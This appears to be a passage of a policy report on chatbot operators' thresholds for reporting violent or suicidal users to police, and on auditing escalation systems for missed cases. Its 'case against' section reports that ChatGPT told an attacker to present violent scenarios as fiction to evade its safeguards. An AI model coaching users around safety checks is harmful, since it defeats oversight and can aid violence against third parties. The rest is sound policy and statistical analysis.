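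The published figure of 200 people does not show how well OpenAI's system works. The figure would be the same if 150 of them would have attacked someone and OpenAI missed ten other attackers, or if only five would have and OpenAI missed 100. The first result would be an extraordinary success, while the second would mean the system was failing at both of its tasks. A rise next quarter would be just as hard to interpret, because it could come from more threats, better detection or a lower threshold.

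OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports as support. One was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life, but a court may also find that the man never intended to carry out the plans. The dates imply that he was detained in June, so this referral was probably not one of the 200.

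If his lawyer's complaint is accurate, there is a problem with the handover. The meaning of "I could kill him" depends on whether it follows a question about anger or a request to write a crime story. Police should receive both sides of the relevant exchange, even if they do not receive the rest of the account's history.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Its *Trust & transparency* page already lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026, along with 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but it doesn't give the number of threats that OpenAI chose to report to the police.

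### Other companies

OpenAI's main competitors have made different choices. Anthropic's December 2025 post *Protecting the well-being of our users* described a small classifier that scans conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for signs of suicide or self-harm. When the classifier finds them, a banner links to helplines. The post did not mention alerts to relatives or friends, but Anthropic's privacy policy lets the company disclose personal data if it decides this is necessary to protect someone's health or safety. Its consumer service is for adults only.

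Google tells users of its Gemini chatbot that human reviewers read some chats to help improve its services, and that it disconnects those chats from users' accounts first. This protects privacy, but a reviewer who reads about a plan for suicide or violence that night may be unable to identify the person who wrote it. This kind of review is different from escalation. Google's general policy on government requests allows it to give agencies information to prevent death or serious injury in emergencies, such as school shootings or suicide prevention cases.

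Meta has long gone further than OpenAI on suicide, at least on its social platforms, where it contacts emergency services when a user seems to be in immediate danger. In November 2018, its chief executive said this had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. In February 2026, Meta said it was building alerts for parents whose teenagers try to discuss suicide or self-harm with its AI chatbots.

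In November 2025, Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, barred under-18s from open-ended chats, the riskiest part of its service. It had earlier offered parents a weekly email showing how long their child spent on the service and with which characters, but not what was said. Parents could see from the email that their child talked to one character for five hours a day, but not whether the child had told the character he wanted to die.

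These policies are hard to compare because the companies describe different parts of the process. A helpline banner addresses the user and an emergency disclosure notifies someone outside the company, but neither requires a specialist to take responsibility for the case.

### What the law requires

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and exempts narrower tools such as customer service bots. Operators must have a published protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by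 a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That count will have the same weakness as OpenAI's 200, because an operator whose chatbot shows a helpline number to everyone who mentions sadness will report many referrals. New York has had a similar law since November 2025. Neither law requires operators to have a human read the conversation or to tell the police about threats to others.

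The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are trying to establish such a duty. They rely on a line of California cases that began in 1976 with *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect people whom their patients threaten. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, argues that the same duty should apply to OpenAI because ChatGPT acted as a kind of therapist for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, as it does books and video games.

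California has since limited therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. So even if the court accepts Stacey's comparison, it may have to decide whether anything in the logs pointed to particular people or to the school.

US privacy law generally allows American companies to report an imminent threat to life, though no statute clearly requires them to. The Stored Communications Act restricts when providers may disclose users' messages, but it lets them tell the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death. In the December ruling, the judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT.

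### The case for telling the police sooner

Advocates of a lower threshold can object to the word "imminent", because a plan that develops over months can fail that test until the last day, when the company may no longer be monitoring the person's account. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account in June, about eight months before the attack in February. Even a reviewer who had known the date of the attack would have had trouble calling it imminent in June.

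Police may also hold information that makes an ambiguous conversation alarming. After the attack, the RCMP, Canada's national police, said officers had visited the family home several times over mental health concerns. They had once seized guns there and later returned them to their lawful owner. OpenAI's reviewers could not have known any of this, but an officer who received a report from them could have read it together with the record of the guns.

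People who report worrying statements sometimes prevent attacks. *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021), a US Secret Service study of 67 disrupted plots against schools, found that friends and classmates were most often the ones who noticed the plotters' statements. Some people now say such things to a chatbot instead, and a company that does not report them removes a chance to intervene. But the study includes only disrupted plots, so it cannot show how many similar reports were about people who would never have hurt anyone.

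A company also has reasons to report too little. Each referral makes work for its staff and is an admission that its product attracts dangerous users, while most missed cases never become public. In *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the law firm Edelson PC asks whether OpenAI's policies accounted for the risk of not reporting or only for the risk of over-reporting. Edelson has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair to ask of any company that sets its reporting threshold alone.

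### The case against

A lower threshold would expose many more private conversations to the police. People use ChatGPT to write thrillers, vent about their bosses and describe intrusive thoughts that horrify them. Reviewers cannot ignore everything that users label as fiction. *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar to present violent scenarios as fictional to get round its safeguards. But if reviewers cannot distinguish novelists from people planning violence and report both, most of the people they report will be novelists. Reports can also name the wrong person, since families share accounts and someone with a stolen password could type a threat to get the owner arrested.

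Police visits can be deadly. In June 2020, an officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, went to check on Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, and shot her dead. In the United States, about one in five people fatally shot by police had a known mental illness, according to a *Washington Post* database. These deaths are rare relative to the number of visits, but they are a reason to send somebody else where possible. Crisis lines rarely need the police. According to the US 988 line, fewer than 2 percent of its calls need emergency services.

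The danger also depends on the country. Some of OpenAI's users live under governments that would welcome reports of "threats" by dissidents, so a single worldwide threshold for contacting local police would be reckless.

The loss of candour is harder to measure. Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. The most common reason was fear of practical consequences, especially being sent to hospital against their will. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared US states before and after they adopted duties to warn like the one in *Tarasoff*. He estimated that mandatory duties increased homicides by 5 percent, perhaps because patients stopped confiding or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is one study of state-level trends, and its results may not apply to chatbots, but it is evidence against assuming that more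 warnings must mean fewer deaths. People who fear being reported can also switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company sees what they write.

A call to the RCMP would not necessarily have prevented the attack. The police already knew about the household and the guns, and they might have added OpenAI's report to a file that nobody acted on.

### What a lower threshold would buy

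Suppose OpenAI refers 200 people to the police in a quarter, 20 of whom would otherwise have attacked someone. With a lower threshold, it refers 2,000 people and identifies ten more would-be attackers, or one in every 180 additional referrals. Most people would accept 180 phone calls or firearms register checks to prevent one school shooting, but they might well refuse 180 visits by armed officers. The right threshold therefore depends on what the police do with a report. OpenAI doesn't control that, but it can ask the police before agreeing on a procedure.

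The case for dropping "imminent" as a strict requirement for reporting threats to others to the police seems stronger than the case for keeping it. A credible plan against real people should reach the police even if the attack may be months away, preferably through a specialist threat assessment unit that can check other records before anyone visits the user. Vague anger and violent fiction should stay with the company's reviewers. They could look at the account again after a few weeks, but only if the company has not banned the user and stopped monitoring.

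Cases involving suicide call for more restraint. A trained person could offer to talk to the user within the chat, and a company with OpenAI's resources could pay crisis services to provide this. If the user agrees, the reviewer could then involve a trusted contact or a local crisis team. The police should be the last resort, for when the user's life is in immediate danger and nobody else can reach them in time.

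## Checking for missed cases and needless escalations

OpenAI can count the 200 people it referred to the police, but it can't count the dangerous users whose conversations no reviewer opened. Other operators have the same problem. Staff usually learn whether a case needed a specialist only when a specialist examines it, so they have to examine some of the cases the system left in ordinary handling to find the ones it missed.

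### Why missed cases stay hidden

A court can find out whether a defendant would skip his hearing only if a judge releases him. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, used this example to show how earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Judges don't release defendants at random, so a model that predicts well for released defendants may predict badly for those kept in jail. Medical researchers have studied a version of this problem, called verification bias, since 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who already look ill.

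D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem at a company that made small loans. If the software would have refused someone a loan officer had accepted, he could check whether the borrower repaid, but he couldn't check the reverse case because no loan had been made. Similarly, staff at a child abuse hotline can count needless investigations but have no results for the families they turn away. Managers who respond only to the errors they can count will therefore tend to raise the threshold for investigating.

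Many cases can go uncounted when few of the people who screen negative are assessed. Hoedeman, Puiman and colleagues (2022), in *A validated Screening instrument for Child Abuse and Neglect (SCAN)*, combined data on 24,963 children whom emergency staff at Dutch hospitals had screened with short questionnaires. Experts assessed the 868 children who screened positive but only 693 of the 24,095 who screened negative. The researchers counted 102 cases of suspected maltreatment when they assumed that the unassessed children were safe, and 209 when they also included reports to regional child abuse centres in the three to six months after the visit.

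All 107 extra cases had screened negative, so on this count the questionnaires had caught at most 49 percent. The three-question tool that the researchers were developing also looked much weaker. Its chance of ranking a maltreated child above another child fell from 79 to 64 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. The figure of 107 may be too high, because a later report does not prove that the child had been abused before the hospital visit. It may also be too low, because some abused children are never reported.

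### When a correct alert looks wrong

The second difficulty is that escalation can change the outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes software that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors prevent the fall with fluids and drugs, so the alert looks like a false alarm in the records.

Suppose a system escalates 100 people, 60 of whom would otherwise have come to serious harm. Specialists protect 45 of those 60, so 15 still come to harm. Another 10 people come to harm in ordinary handling.

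| | What would have happened without help | What the records show |
|---|---:|---:|
| Escalated people who come to harm | 60 | 15 |
| Apparently needless escalations | 40 | 85 |
| Unescalated people who come to harm | 10 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 60 / 70 = 86% | 15 / 25 = 60% |

Good specialists can make the trigger look less accurate, because they prevent the harm it predicted. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect for hospital software and proposed formulas to correct it, which require a good estimate of how much the treatment helps. They point out that outcomes are still usable for people who triggered no alert, since no alert affected their care. For escalated cases, it is safer to ask a second specialist, who does not know the outcome, whether each case needed escalation at the time.

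Training a model on the distorted records can do more damage. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) compares two models trained on more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's hotline. One predicted whether the hotline would receive another report about the family within six months, whatever the county had done. The other estimated the chance of a new report if nobody investigated. The first model underestimated the risk to families whom investigations had helped, and it rated families the county turned away as riskier than those it investigated. At predicting removal from home, the first model scored 0.48, slightly worse than chance, and the second scored 0.62. The second model's method assumes that the data include everything that influenced both the screeners' decisions and the families' risk, which nobody can verify.

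### Five places to look

| Method | What it finds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random review of unescalated cases | Misses of every kind that a reader can recognise | Rare misses take thousands of reviews |
| Heavier sampling just below the threshold | Misses that a slightly lower threshold would have caught | Says little about cases that scored near zero |
| Later records from hospitals, police or other agencies | Harm that the operator never heard about | Takes months, and the harm may have a new cause |
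| Complaints and appeals | Bad handling that people noticed, often needless escalation | People whom the system missed seldom know it |
| Reviews of deaths and serious incidents | How one case got past several safeguards | Gives no error rate, and hindsight distorts judgement |

Random review works best when the evidence is in the file. A clinician can reread a chatbot conversation and find the sentence the software missed. Rereading an asylum screening form will not reveal torture the applicant never mentioned, so an asylum office would have to offer a random sample of applicants a second interview with a trained interviewer. A hotline can reread rejected calls, but it should not send investigators to randomly chosen homes to get more accurate statistics.

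Similarly, platforms have reason not to rely on complaints, because users' reports do not show what users saw. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest therefore estimates the share of all views that go to posts breaking a rule.

A death review can expose failures that no sample would catch, such as two units each believing that the other had the case. Judging the escalation trigger requires figures from outside the review, as with Spain's review of killings after VioGén assessments. Reviewers also know the outcome, which can bias their judgment. An agency can reduce this bias by mixing the file with similar ones that ended well and asking specialists, without telling them the outcomes, which cases they would have escalated.

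Experiments can fill some of the gaps. Ansari and colleagues discuss withholding alerts for randomly chosen patients, which gives clean results but may put those patients at risk. A safer trial would compare two teams of screeners, one with the software and one without. If the hotline randomly assigns many calls to the teams, both receive roughly the same number of children in danger, so a team that finds 20 more has missed about 20 fewer. D'Amour explains that such a trial can measure the difference in misses between the teams even though the total stays unknown.

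### The Ash audit

Ash is Slingshot AI's chatbot for mental health support. When a user seems at risk, it is supposed to give crisis resources, such as the number for the US 988 line. A separate classifier reads the user's messages and can show a banner with similar information. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) searched 20,000 real conversations for cases where both safeguards failed. The users had agreed to share their data for research.

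A language model judge checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flags needed from the judge's four readings | 1 | 3 | |
| Conversations that met this rule | 576 | 224 | 800 |
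| Caught by the classifier as well | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Left for psychologists to read | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed suicide or self-harm content | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the conversation. In another, Ash persuaded the user to commit to contacting a person but gave no hotline. In the third, Ash calmed someone who wanted to cut herself, and she later thanked it. The researchers applied a strict standard in counting all three as failures, though the last two users may have received help that was more useful than a hotline number.

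The published failure rate of 0.38 percent is these three failures divided by all 800 flagged conversations, including 264 in which the psychologists found no risk and 456 that they did not read at this stage. Ash failed in three of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, or 3.75 percent. This second rate better measures how well the chatbot protects people when the classifier fails.

The audit also had too few reviewers, as do the systems it was meant to check. The researchers tightened the rule in December because the September rule produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep up with. They had some grounds for this, since none of the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags turned out to be a failure.

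Because the judge can also miss cases, clinicians read 600 conversations chosen at random from the 20,000, without seeing the judge's or the classifier's results. They found risk in six. Ash had given crisis resources in all six, and the judge had flagged all six along with five harmless conversations.

### What no misses in 600 can prove

If a share p of all conversations are failures, the chance of finding none in n random conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest plausible p is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

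(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With no failures in 600 conversations, the upper bound on p is 3/600, or 0.5 percent.

The 0.5 percent failure rate is a share of all conversations, and only about 1 percent of the sample contained any risk. Ash could therefore be failing half the people who need help.

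The sensitivity figures lead to the same conclusion. A system with sensitivity s catches all six cases with probability s⁶. At a sensitivity of 54 percent, that probability is about 2.5 percent, the usual cut-off for the lower end of a 95 percent interval. Catching six out of six is therefore compatible with any sensitivity from 54 to 100 percent, for both Ash and the judge.

The wider search makes the bottom of that range unlikely, because it found only three failures in 20,000 conversations. But Ash and the judge are both language models and may misinterpret the same people. One user invented a code in which colours stood for levels of danger. The classifier missed later messages that used only the code, while Ash interpreted them correctly. If both Ash and the judge had misinterpreted them, the conversation would have been found only if it was among the 600 chosen at random.

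Four of the six researchers work for the company that makes Ash, and the company helped fund the research of a fifth. The transcripts are rightly private, so outsiders cannot check them. People who share their data may differ from those who refuse. The audit measured whether users received crisis resources, which are a form of interim protection. It did not measure whether they used those resources or whether a human took over. Because the researchers worked with old, anonymous data, they could not contact the three people whom the system had failed. A company's routine audit should take place within days and let the reviewer escalate anyone still at risk.

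### How many reviews are enough

An auditor who finds no misses among n true cases can be 95 percent confident that sensitivity is above a target s if sⁿ is less than 0.05. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021), which is about searches through legal documents, gives a minimum of 14 true cases for a target of 80 percent. The other rows use the same calculation.

| Sensitivity to show | True cases needed, with no misses | Random conversations at a 1% base rate |
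|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 14 | 1,400 |
| 90% | 29 | 2,900 |
| 95% | 59 | 5,900 |
| 99% | 299 | 29,900 |

Reviewing 5,900 conversations at five minutes each takes almost 500 hours. If the system misses one case, the number of true cases needed to show 95 percent sensitivity rises from 59 to 93. Even a good system will often fail the test, since one with a true sensitivity of 97 percent has an 83 percent chance of missing at least one of 59 cases.

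Stratified sampling can make an audit more productive. The auditor divides cases into bands, reviews a larger share of some bands than others, and scales each result up to the size of its band. Suppose 100,000 conversations include 1,000 with real risk. The system escalates 2,000 conversations, including 900 of the risky ones, and misses the other 100. The auditor can do 1,000 reviews.

| Unescalated conversations | Number | Missed cases among them | Reviews if purely random | Reviews if stratified |
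|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Just below the threshold | 3,000 | 80 | 31 | 260 |
| All lower scores | 95,000 | 20 | 969 | 740 |
| Misses the auditor can expect to find | | | 1 | 7 |

If the auditor finds a miss in seven of the 260 reviews near the threshold, the estimate for that band is 7/260 × 3,000, or about 81 misses. With this split, the estimate of total misses is as precise as one from about 2,800 random reviews. But the auditor would have to guess where the misses were before choosing the split.

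Savings vary. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combined bands with heavier sampling of cases where the software seemed more likely to be wrong. On handwritten digits, where the software erred about 1 percent of the time, 100 reviews were roughly as precise as 900 random ones. On loan defaults, the gain was only about 40 percent. On breast cancer data, choosing cases by score alone did slightly worse than choosing at random, because the scores predicted errors poorly. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) found a saving of at most 12.9 percent in one two-band design.

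Stratifying the sample does little to help prove a strict limit on missed cases. If staff review 740 low-scoring conversations and find no misses, the rule of three still allows for up to 385 among all 95,000. To rule out more than 50, staff would have to read about 5,700. The chatbots' confident mistakes about psychiatric emergencies showed that missed cases could well have low scores.

Using a judge model to find cases would take less reading than random sampling, but it would establish sensitivity only for the kinds of case the judge detects. Six of the 11 conversations that Ash's judge flagged in the random sample showed real risk. At that rate, an auditor could collect 59 true cases from about 110 flagged conversations instead of 5,900 random ones. An operator could use flagged conversations to watch for changes each week and also read 500 random ones a month, or 6,000 a year.

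### Reading the results by group and language

Overall figures can look good even when the system serves one group badly. The figures below are invented quarterly results for a benefits agency. A second specialist, who does not see the first decision, judges which escalations were needless. An override here means a reviewer closed a case against the system's recommendation.

| Claimants | Misses per 1,000 audited cases | Needless share of escalations | Typical wait | Overrides | Serious harm within six months of review |
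|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English speakers over 25 | 1 | 60% | 2 hours | 10% | 3% |
| Arabic speakers | 6 | 85% | 2 hours | 10% | 3% |
| Under-25s | 6 | 20% | 2 hours | 10% | 3% |
| Polish speakers | 1 | 60% | 19 hours | 10% | 8% |
| Deaf claimants | 1 | 60% | 2 hours | 40% | 8% |

Missed cases and needless escalations are both common for Arabic speakers, which suggests the trigger is poor. The classifier may have been trained on English messages and be unable to tell danger from ordinary complaint in Arabic. Lowering the threshold would catch more cases but would also overwhelm reviewers with needless escalations.

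The screening misses many cases among under-25s and escalates few needlessly, so their threshold is probably too high. The auditor can check by looking at the missed cases' scores, which should be just below the threshold if this is right. If they are near zero, the trigger is at fault here too.

The system is as good at identifying vulnerable Polish speakers as vulnerable English speakers, but Polish speakers wait 19 hours for a reviewer and fare worse afterwards. The agency needs more reviewers who speak Polish. Deaf claimants reach a reviewer promptly, but reviewers close far more of their cases, and more of these claimants come to harm. The reviewers may be working without a sign language interpreter, or they may have learned to distrust alerts about this group.

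Differences this large can still be due to chance. If two groups have the same true miss rate and the auditor finds seven misses in total across equal samples, a split of six to one or worse happens about one time in eight. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. If the auditor finds no misses in 50 Somali conversations, the true miss rate could still be as high as 6 percent. The agency should therefore oversample small groups and combine data from several quarters. It also needs auditors who read the language, because a poor machine translation could cause the auditor and the classifier to miss the same cases. As with Allegheny's racial gaps, a fair comparison is between people with similar needs.

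### When to stop the system

Accuracy after launch is a poor guide to whether to stop using a model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy, but they no longer get it and die sooner, as the model predicted. The model stays accurate even though its use harms patients. In other settings, accuracy falls because staff are preventing the harm that the software predicts.

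*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises setting the limits that trigger changes in advance, finding the cause before altering the model, and repeating all the original tests after any change. For a target of 95 percent sensitivity, an agency could set limits on the number of misses in 59 true cases. No misses would show that the system meets the target. If the system met the target, seven or more misses would happen only about 3 percent of the time, so the agency should stop using it at that point. One to six misses would be inconclusive, and the agency should keep sampling and, if it has the reviewers, lower the escalation threshold in the meantime.

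Some failures justify suspending the software without statistical evidence. A fixed rule should catch every case it covers, so if even one infant with a recorded unexplained bruise stays in ordinary handling, that is reason enough to suspend the software until someone finds the fault. Suspension is also justified if urgent cases pass their deadlines without interim protection, or if the operator stops auditing and can no longer tell what the software misses.

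Switching the whole system off may make things worse, because people only the classifier was finding would return to the ordinary queue. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists restricting a system as an option alongside retraining and withdrawing it. The benefits agency could keep the alerts running and suspend any function that can hurt people, such as preparing to stop payments. An asylum office could take the affected group out of the accelerated procedure where the law allows. Both steps protect people while staff look for the fault, without requiring a specialist to read every file first.
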